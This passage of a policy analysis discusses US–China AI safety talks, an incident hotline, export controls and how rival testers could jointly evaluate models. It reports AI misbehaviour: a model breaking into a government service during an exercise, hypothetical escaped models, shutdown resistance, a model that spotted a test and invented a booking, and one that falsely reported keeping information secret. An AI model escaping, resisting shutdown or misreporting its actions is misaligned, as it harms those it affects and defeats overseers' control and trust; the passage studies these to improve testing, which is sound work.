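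The substance is nearly identical. The White House also says that the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese officials still call it AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account of the presidents' November meeting, Xi talks about artificial intelligence and Trump about super intelligence.

Despite the difference in names, the two governments probably mean the same thing, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But the term usually means a system far more capable than any human, and a dialogue limited to such systems might exclude a present-day model that helps a criminal break into a hospital. The governments would therefore want a plainer definition before writing rules about which incidents to report.

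China's Commerce Ministry names He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the dialogue. Neither is in charge of a testing body, and CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury. He Lifeng has a loose connection to CnAISDA, since he ran the National Development and Reform Commission until 2023 and CnAISDA reportedly comes under that commission, but nothing suggests that he has involved the network. On 8 October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the next meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). The Foreign Ministry, which ran the Geneva talks for China, is therefore apparently not running these.

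The two sides settled less on AI than on agriculture. In the same round of talks, they created an agriculture working group led jointly by China's Commerce Ministry and the US Trade Representative's office, provided for regulators from both countries to take part, and set the end of 2026 as the deadline for its first meeting. The AI dialogue got only two leaders and a deadline. The Commerce Ministry's text doesn't mention an AI working group or a technical agency, and neither it nor the White House passage that Stan quotes names CAISI or CnAISDA.

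### What happened in November?

The best official hint of a role for testers came on 10 November, when Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. He also said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, according to The Straits Times. But he was describing an American agenda, and China's public summary did not mention pre-release testing, as EconoTimes pointed out a week later. The governments had still not announced a date for the exchange.

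Chinese aims for November appear in an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, which 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article identifies three:

- a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
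- rules for reporting incidents
- full Chinese participation in discussions of AI, with more countries also having a say

The first of these is closer to Bessent's item than it looks. Officials can quickly agree that "serious loss of control" is bad, but to grade a real model they need a test and a cutoff score for each grade. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines are already an attempt at this. If a meeting took up both agendas, the two sides would soon need their testers.

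Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

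The most specific result was the understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's account, Bessent first applied it to "any" military decisions and then to "major" operations, and the second wording could exclude many drones. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It gives CAISI and CnAISDA no obvious role, since neither is known to test military systems.

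There is no public record of the promised exchange as a separate session, nor of a list of participants or an agreed text on testing. On 24 November, the caption to an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The governments may have met quietly, or they may count the discussion in Shenzhen as the exchange, which would be consistent with Bessent's remark about the summit. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped for two results: a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Chan thought both were feasible. In November there was no public sign of either beyond what the governments had agreed in September.

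### The incident channel

Bessent worked on the channel at the talks before the September summit, and some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent says it should let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The governments have not said publicly who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what a government should do when notified.

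The two governments may not have the same kind of incident in mind. Stan reports that the United States originally proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, while the Yuyuan Tantian article refers to models that escape or get out of control. These definitions overlap but would treat some cases differently. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, an American official applying the national-security test might not have alerted China, but a Chinese official who wanted to know about every escape would have expected an alert.

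Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An example makes the problem clearer. Suppose that a model escapes from a test at a company in Hangzhou and starts breaking into an American cloud provider. An alert would have to pass through several hands:

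1. The company notices, and tells the Chinese government.
2. Someone in Beijing decides that the incident is serious enough to report.
3. The message reaches Washington with enough detail to be useful, such as which model it is, where the attack is coming from and whether the company has managed to stop it.
4. Someone in Washington decides whether to believe it.

CAISI could help most with the last step. An accident is a believable explanation only if the model could have carried out the attack without a person directing it, and CAISI's tests show roughly what a model can do alone. Kimi K3, for example, managed only one complete attack on the simulated network. If the escaped model was much weaker than Kimi K3 and the real attack was expert and patient, American officials would have good reason to suspect that a person directed it. However, CAISI's published results come from models it could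 download or reach through a host, and the escaped model may be one that nobody outside the company has seen.

CnAISDA is a less natural choice for the Chinese end of an emergency line, which must be staffed at all hours, because it has no known staff of its own. CNCERT, China's computer emergency response team, already handles security incidents. The scientists in CnAISDA's network could be more useful before an emergency, helping the two governments agree on definitions, and afterwards, working out what went wrong.

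The Yuyuan Tantian article calls for firm rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and for some consequence when a government fails to report. Chan suggested a gentler start, "selective sharing", in which the two sides would first discuss limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and expand the arrangement over time. His approach looks more realistic for the first year, because neither government is likely to accept a penalty for withholding something it considers secret. But voluntary reporting tends to fail in the cases that matter most, because a government has the strongest reason to delay when an incident embarrasses it. Chan's approach would therefore eventually need something like the rules in the Chinese article.

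### What does the Entity List forbid?

The clearest legal obstacle to working with CnAISDA is that one of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), is on the Entity List. The list is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which a bureau of the Commerce Department enforces. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation an item that the regulations cover must first get a licence, which the department can refuse. Items include software and technical know-how as well as chips. The rule also applies to American items already abroad, so a partner in London would need a licence to pass them on to BAAI.

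But the list restricts exports, not all dealings. It does not forbid receiving something from a listed organisation, and it generally does not cover material that is already public. CAISI could discuss its published guidance with BAAI and point it to a public benchmark, but it would probably need a licence to send BAAI the unpublished tasks in PortBench.

CAISI's own work shows that it is easier to move material in the other direction, from listed Chinese companies to the US. The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025, but CAISI still downloaded and tested the company's GLM-5.2 in 2026.

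Sharing unpublished test software with CnAISDA is difficult in practice because CnAISDA is a network. If CAISI put the software in a folder that all the members could open, it would also be releasing it to BAAI. CAISI could avoid this by dealing with one unlisted laboratory that promised in writing not to pass anything on. That would be legally simpler, but it would leave CnAISDA with little to do.

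Congress could make cooperation much harder. Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would restrict AI research with Chinese organisations and trade in AI technology with China in both directions. Read strictly, a ban on importing Chinese AI could even hinder CAISI's downloads, though its supporters surely don't intend that. The bill remains a proposal. Since 2011, a narrower restriction known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA and the White House science office from bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance. It is a clause in a spending law, and Congress could easily add NIST to such a clause. It might do so if a testing project angered an influential committee.

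### Copying and competition

Another obstacle is American anger about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the trade talks began, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials, in talks with the Americans in July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

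People familiar with Chinese AI development told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors in China's progress, while an American official said that Washington saw it as the main one. The dispute affects testing because a thorough evaluation looks much like distillation from the outside, since both involve sending a model thousands of difficult questions and storing the answers. An American company that found a Shanghai laboratory doing this could not easily tell why, and even honest testers would end up with answers that a Chinese developer might want.

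The two sides can avoid this problem by starting with open-weight models, or by having CAISI run the questions itself and send back only scores.

CAISI's mandate is also a difficulty, since it requires CAISI to assess Chinese models as an adversary's products. The day after Shenzhen, Bessent likewise called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese tester might reasonably wonder whether a frank remark about a weakness in DeepSeek's safeguards would appear in the next American report. The partners could agree beforehand on what each may publish, but CAISI does not fully control its publications, so its promise would need White House approval.

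CAISI's place within the Commerce Department complicates any role in the talks. The department enforces the Entity List, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Beijing would see even a friendly proposal from CAISI as coming from a department that is trying to slow China's AI industry.

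### How far should the talks go?

MacCarthy and Schonander propose exchanging technical practice without bargaining. The best argument for this is that each side gains from the other's competence. If a Chinese laboratory learns to build a test environment that its models cannot break out of, American networks are safer, whether or not China offers anything in return. Sheehan made a similar case at the Brookings event. He proposed exchanges on how to test for loss of control, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build secure test environments, or "sandboxes". He expected the best near-term result to be less than cooperation but better than unrestrained competition.

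James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, is sceptical about bigger bargains but could accept much of this. He told the same audience that arms control was the wrong model for now, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data it needs. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject for talks.

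One objection is that safety knowledge can be misused. Explaining how a model escaped means describing the flaw it used, which an intelligence service could try to exploit in someone else's sandbox. Security researchers routinely fix a flaw before they publish it, and the two sides could do the same. A more troubling objection is that better containment may encourage laboratories to run riskier experiments. It might, but laboratories in both countries already run risky experiments, some of them with poor containment.

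Critics also worry about where the exchange could lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in late September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on 28 September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These positions are far apart, but two teams comparing how they test a model would be compatible with both. It would conflict with the US position if China wanted to present the results to the UN as the beginning of a global standard.

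Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations favours limited talks combined with pressure on chips. The case for this is that training and running the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so a country with fewer chips will have fewer dangerous models and get them later. That gives the leading country time to work on safety. China also has its own reasons to fear an AI that escapes control, so the United States shouldn't need to offer chips in exchange for Chinese caution. On this view, talks are useful for emergencies but harmful if they become an argument for loosening export controls.

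The events of November give this position some support. Washington tightened the chip rules just before the summit, but Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI risks. The dispute continued, as *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports, but it did not end the talks. It is unclear whether a Chinese engineer would speak freely to CAISI in the same week.

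The main reply is that the pressure may not be working as intended. Chinese commentators in Asia Times argue that more curbs only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent came close to agreeing. He said China had placed few orders for the Nvidia H200, the best chip it may buy with a licence, as it tried to build its own supply, though he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. China Daily cites an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only about 3% on benchmarks, down from about 15% earlier in the year. That estimate probably understates the gap, since CAISI found a much wider one on the long practical tasks that matter most for cyberattacks. Still, the chip controls have not stopped Chinese models from becoming dangerous enough to be worth discussing.

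A lead in AI also offers limited protection. An American company's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and giving OpenAI more chips and DeepSeek fewer would not have prevented that. The leader may be the most likely to have the next such accident, because it trains the strongest models first.

Chinese opinion ranges from hope to deep suspicion. Yuyuan Tantian talked to people including a former OpenAI engineer and participants in unofficial dialogues, and found the prospects for cooperation better than a few months earlier. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could move first and build trust if Washington was slow. Many of the companies are in California, but the state could not give a Chinese laboratory access to CAISI or commit the federal government to answering an alert.

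Asia Times found suspicion in Chinese state media and among commentators that the Trump administration wanted the dialogue because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The administration did tighten them within two months. It may also have feared losing the race, but that is a weak reason to refuse the dialogue, because a rival with selfish motives can still send an accurate warning about an escaped model.

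Abiri, writing in Caixin, argues that the talks should go beyond an exchange and next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That subject would suit CAISI's expertise better than anything now on the official agenda, but the difference between China's compulsory filing system and America's voluntary testing would complicate the discussion. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulations to control and suppress the technology, so for now American officials could probably compare pre-release duties but not agree to impose them.

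Chan argued that even a limited official dialogue gives Chinese experts the "green light from the top" they need before they can engage seriously. This applies especially to CnAISDA. Although the September agreement mentions neither body, it may therefore have made it safer for a scientist in Shanghai to answer an email from CAISI. American testers need a similar signal from the White House, and Kratsios's warning will not have encouraged them.

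The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A one-sentence agreement to set up a technical working group, like the one on agriculture, would be enough to give CAISI a formal place and let China name its own testers. The subject would compete with tariffs for the presidents' time, since the trade truce expires on 10 January.

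## What could the two sides assess together now?

CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could begin comparing test methods now. With their governments' permission, they could each test the same open-weight model within months. They could exchange results on closed models only in a limited way, and testing each other's unreleased models is not feasible. The table lists these four levels of joint work from least to most trust required.

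| Joint work | Access needed | Staff needed | Permission needed | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing definitions and methods | Published documents | A few testers on each side | Leave to talk to the other side | Yes, and CnAISDA could host the talks |
| Testing the same open-weight model | A download, and computers to run it | A working test team on each side for a month or two | Leave to compare results | Yes for CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory; CnAISDA has no testers |
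| Exchanging results on closed models | Each side's access to its own country's models | Testers, and people to clear results for release | Consent from the developers and both governments | Only for a few agreed scores |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Pre-release access to foreign models | Testers, security staff and company engineers | Approval from the developers and senior leaders in both countries | No |

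### Definitions and methods

The two sides would first have to agree on what their terms mean. If two teams report that a model "resisted shutdown", one may mean that it argued and the other that it rewrote a file to keep itself running. Even close allies have this problem. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which summarizes American and British tests from 2024, notes that the two countries have different ideas of what counts as a harmful request.

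Talks about methods can leave out the most dangerous details. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a copy of a *Foreign Affairs* article by Christina Knight and Scott Singer, proposes that the two countries discuss how to look for risks but not exactly what they find. For example, they could compare how they organise teams that attack a model's safeguards, but keep the successful attacks to themselves. In biology, they could discuss which harmless experiments can stand in for dangerous ones when testers measure whether a model helps people in a laboratory. Knight and Singer would include CnAISDA experts in the dialogue. They also suggest that the British institute talk to both sides when relations are bad.

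The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. They consider shared protocols and ways of verifying facts about AI systems promising areas for rivals to cooperate on. They are more worried about tests for weapons risks and about safety research that also makes a rival's models more capable.

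The two sides could base shared protocols on existing guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that teams score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts when they want to find each model's best performance. Testers should adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another set that they didn't look at while adjusting.

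However, the guidance leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the subjects the United States and China would most want to discuss. Ten friendly members also took 20 months from the network's launch to publish it, and CAISI and a Chinese partner are unlikely to agree on the harder subjects any faster.

CAISI has the staff for such talks but would need the White House's approval. According to *AI Safety in China*, a Tsinghua expert has called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow exchanges on evaluation and terminology, along with joint or parallel exercises.

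### The same open-weight model

Open-weight models solve much of the access problem. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (The Wire China, 2026), Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper recommend starting with them, but warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. American competitors would welcome a joint finding that a Chinese model is dangerous, so the partners would be wise to test an American open-weight model at the same time.

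Having the same model doesn't guarantee the same score. Just before its first meeting in November 2024, the International Network had American, British and Singaporean testers try this with Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. Technical staff met every week during the exercise, which ran from October to November. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes two disagreements:

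- On school mathematics problems, Singapore first got 89.9%, while the final scores were 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams shared their code and records and found differences in how their software extracted the answers and how long it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.
- On reading comprehension, the Americans got 82.7, the Singaporeans 77.5 and the British 73.3 on a scale that combines accuracy and completeness. The Americans had spent more time improving their prompts and let the model reason in writing before it answered.

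The first disagreement came mostly from a bug and went away once the teams found it. The second came from a difference in method, which debugging could not remove, so the teams could only explain it or agree on one way of prompting.

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the exercise's leaders and does not list the United States among the participants. The United States did not join the third exercise in July 2025 either, although the testers used CAISI's version of a set of hacking tasks. More recently, CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain.

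In the third exercise, the participants moved on to agents. British, EU and Australian teams ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the changes made surprisingly little difference. Neither removing one of the agent's tools nor rewording the instructions had a significant effect. The choice of task set mattered most by far. But UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, so those faults may have caused some of the failures.

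The latest exercise of this kind, from June 2026, is the closest to what CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory might do. Singapore and South Korea agreed on 12 office and customer-service tasks, and each built its own software to test whether agents using three models would leak private information. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two countries' results for each model, separately for the six Singaporean tasks and the six Korean ones. In five of these six comparisons, the countries' rates of fully correct and safe runs were within 5 percentage points of each other. In the sixth, the model labelled Model B succeeded in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of South Korea's.

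The two teams agreed that Model B was safe, since it met every applicable safety requirement in all 60 Singaporean runs and 59 of the 60 Korean ones. They disagreed about how often it did the job properly. Several differences in the set-up could explain this. For example, Singapore used imitation versions of some online tools where South Korea used live ones, and the agents talked to their simulated users in different ways.

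### When is a gap real?

Suppose that CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory both download Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's open-weight successor to Kimi K3. They give it the same hacking task 100 times, starting afresh each time so that the attempts are independent. CAISI records 61 successes and Shanghai 52. (These numbers are invented.) Before anyone looks for a cause, the teams should work out how large a gap chance alone could produce. The standard error of the difference is:

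SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts. With the figures from the example:

SE = √( 0.61 × 0.39/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100 ) ≈ 0.070, or 7 percentage points

The 9-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. If the two set-ups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. An official who announced that the Chinese team had underestimated the model would be claiming much more than the evidence supports.

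If each team makes 400 attempts and gets the same rates, with 244 and 208 successes, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. The gap is then about 2.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large only about one time in a hundred. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts, which quickly becomes a lot of work when each attempt means attacking a whole simulated network.

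For Model B, with 60 runs on each side, the formula gives a standard error of about 9 points. This is a rough figure because the runs came from six different tasks. The 23-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but chance is a little more likely than the standard error suggests because this was the largest of six comparisons.

Testers also learn little about a model's general skill by repeating one task. In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues found that after about five attempts at each task, further attempts did little to reduce uncertainty about the success rate. After that, the two teams would do better to add new tasks.

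A gap that is too large to be chance still has to come from somewhere, and the model may not be the reason. The two teams might differ in:

- Prompts. Better instructions were worth up to 9 points in the reading test with Llama.
- Tools. An agent with a working program for analysing software may solve a task that another agent can't start.
- Computing budget. Doubling the amount of text that the agents could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) achieved almost nothing in the third exercise. A stronger model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro might make better use of the extra budget, and UK AISI warns that a low limit could then hide some of its ability.
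- The copy of the model. One team may run a compressed version to save memory, or make a mistake when setting it up.

More attempts do not fix any of these problems. If Shanghai's software misread one correct answer in ten, 10,000 attempts would give a precise score that was still wrong. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn in a technical report on a 2024 test that their error bars leave out the effect of different agent designs.

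The teams could best find the cause by swapping set-ups. If CAISI's score drops to about 52% when it uses Shanghai's prompts, and Shanghai's score rises to about 61% when it uses CAISI's, the prompts probably caused the difference. The teams would need to exchange code and full records of the attempts, as the three institutes did in 2024. Using public tasks and software would avoid most of the export-control problems.

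Both teams have the skills and computers to run the test. CAISI would probably have more trouble getting permission to hand over its records than finding people to do the work.

### Closed and unreleased models

The best-documented joint tests of unreleased models are from late 2024, when the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each developer gave both institutes access for a limited time. The institutes ran separate tests, compared their findings and reported them to the developer before it released the model.

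For o1, staff first tried a small set of tasks and read the results to find problems. They adjusted their prompts and software, ran all the tasks, fixed more bugs and ran them all again. They had to do this because the early version of o1 often had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The table shows the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
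|---|---|---|
| American: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| British: "apprentice"-level hacking tasks | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| American: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| British: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |

Neither model was far ahead of those already available, except o1 at cryptography puzzles. The two institutes mostly ran different tasks, which gave them a broader picture of each model in the short time they had, but neither could use its scores to check the other's. A US–China test would need at least some shared tasks, because much of the reason for doing it is to let each side check the other's results.

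The o1 test also shows why exchanging scores alone is not enough. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the public summary, gives o1's score on the British apprentice tasks as 36%, while the technical report gives 46%. The best comparison model also scored 46%, so a reader of the summary would think o1 was clearly worse when the two were level. The wrong figure may have come from the earlier summary about Claude, which has 36% in the same place. UK AISI's summary of the third network exercise also differs from the full report. In the report, Model E did worse when the testers made its answers more random, and Model F was hardly affected, but the summary swaps the two models.

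People who trust each other would see these as small slips, but Washington or Beijing could easily mistake a 10-point error for deception. Each score should therefore come with the model's exact version, the settings, the state of its safeguards and at least some records of what it did.

The two sides could begin with closed models already on sale, since CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory have both published scores for some of them. CAISI also has unpublished results from its early access to American models, but it would need the companies and the White House to agree before sharing them. The Chinese side has less to offer, since its testers seem to have little early access to Chinese models. Test results can be sensitive, and Britain published no biology findings from either of the 2024 tests.

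Letting the other side test an unreleased model would be much harder. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive", and both would keep the subject off the agenda. Secrecy about the tests would add to the problem. Experts from the NSA reviewed records of o1's hacking attempts for the American institute in 2024. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to want the NSA to review its next model, and OpenAI would presumably object to a review by China's Ministry of State Security.

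### Why is loss of control harder to test?

Many hacking tests end in a clear pass or fail, so even two teams that dislike each other can agree on the result. On the American challenges in 2024, the model either submitted the right secret code or ran out of steps.

Tests for loss of control have no such code. If an agent is told to stop but finishes saving a file first, one tester may call that resistance and another may call it acceptable. Testers often use a second AI model to judge what an agent did, and in the third exercise the verdicts of two such models differed from people's in about 23% and 28% of cases. Singapore and South Korea got much closer agreement in 2026 by asking their AI judge narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained a password. In the records that people checked, the judge's answers matched theirs on 99.3% of the individual requirements for the Singaporean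 tasks and 95.6% for the Korean ones.

In one of the remaining disagreements, an agent that was supposed to remove private information from a set of reports read only their titles. The AI judge rated its data handling as safe, but the human reviewer thought the run hadn't tested this. Shutdown tests have the same problem, because a run in which the model never notices the order to stop doesn't test whether it would obey.

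Another problem is that a test for loss of control has to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A hacking test only measures ability, so testers push the model as hard as they can, and a single success is proof. If they push a model to resist shutdown, its resistance may only show that it follows instructions. If they don't push, the result depends on the particular situation they invented. Anthropic had this problem when it and OpenAI tested each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports Anthropic as saying that designing the scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Anthropic thought that no single team could explore all of them, which is a good argument for bringing in a second team, even if that team is Chinese.

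Bad behaviour may also be so rare that both teams miss it. If they both run a shutdown test 100 times and see no resistance, their results agree, but a model that resists 3% of the time would still pass all 100 attempts about one time in twenty. With 400 attempts, the same is true of a model that resists about 0.75% of the time, which is still a lot for a model that people use millions of times a day.

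Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested. In the Singapore–Korea exercise, an agent that could not open a flight-booking site concluded that it was in "a demo/test environment" and made up a reservation. Baek and colleagues saw explicit awareness of being tested in only one of their 12 tasks. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and the International Network treats measuring this unstated awareness as an open problem. Two teams could therefore get the same reassuring score because the model recognised both of their tests.

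The records can help if testers look at what the agent did as well as what it said. In another run, an agent told a customer about confidential warnings on the customer's account, then reported that it had kept them secret.

A sensible first project on loss of control would be to judge existing records before running new tests. One team could give an open-weight model 50 tasks, order it to stop partway through each, and send the complete records to the other team. Both teams would then independently mark whether the model noticed the order, whether it stopped, and whether it did anything to prevent the shutdown. If they could not agree on most of the 50, they would know that their definitions needed more work before any score would be useful.
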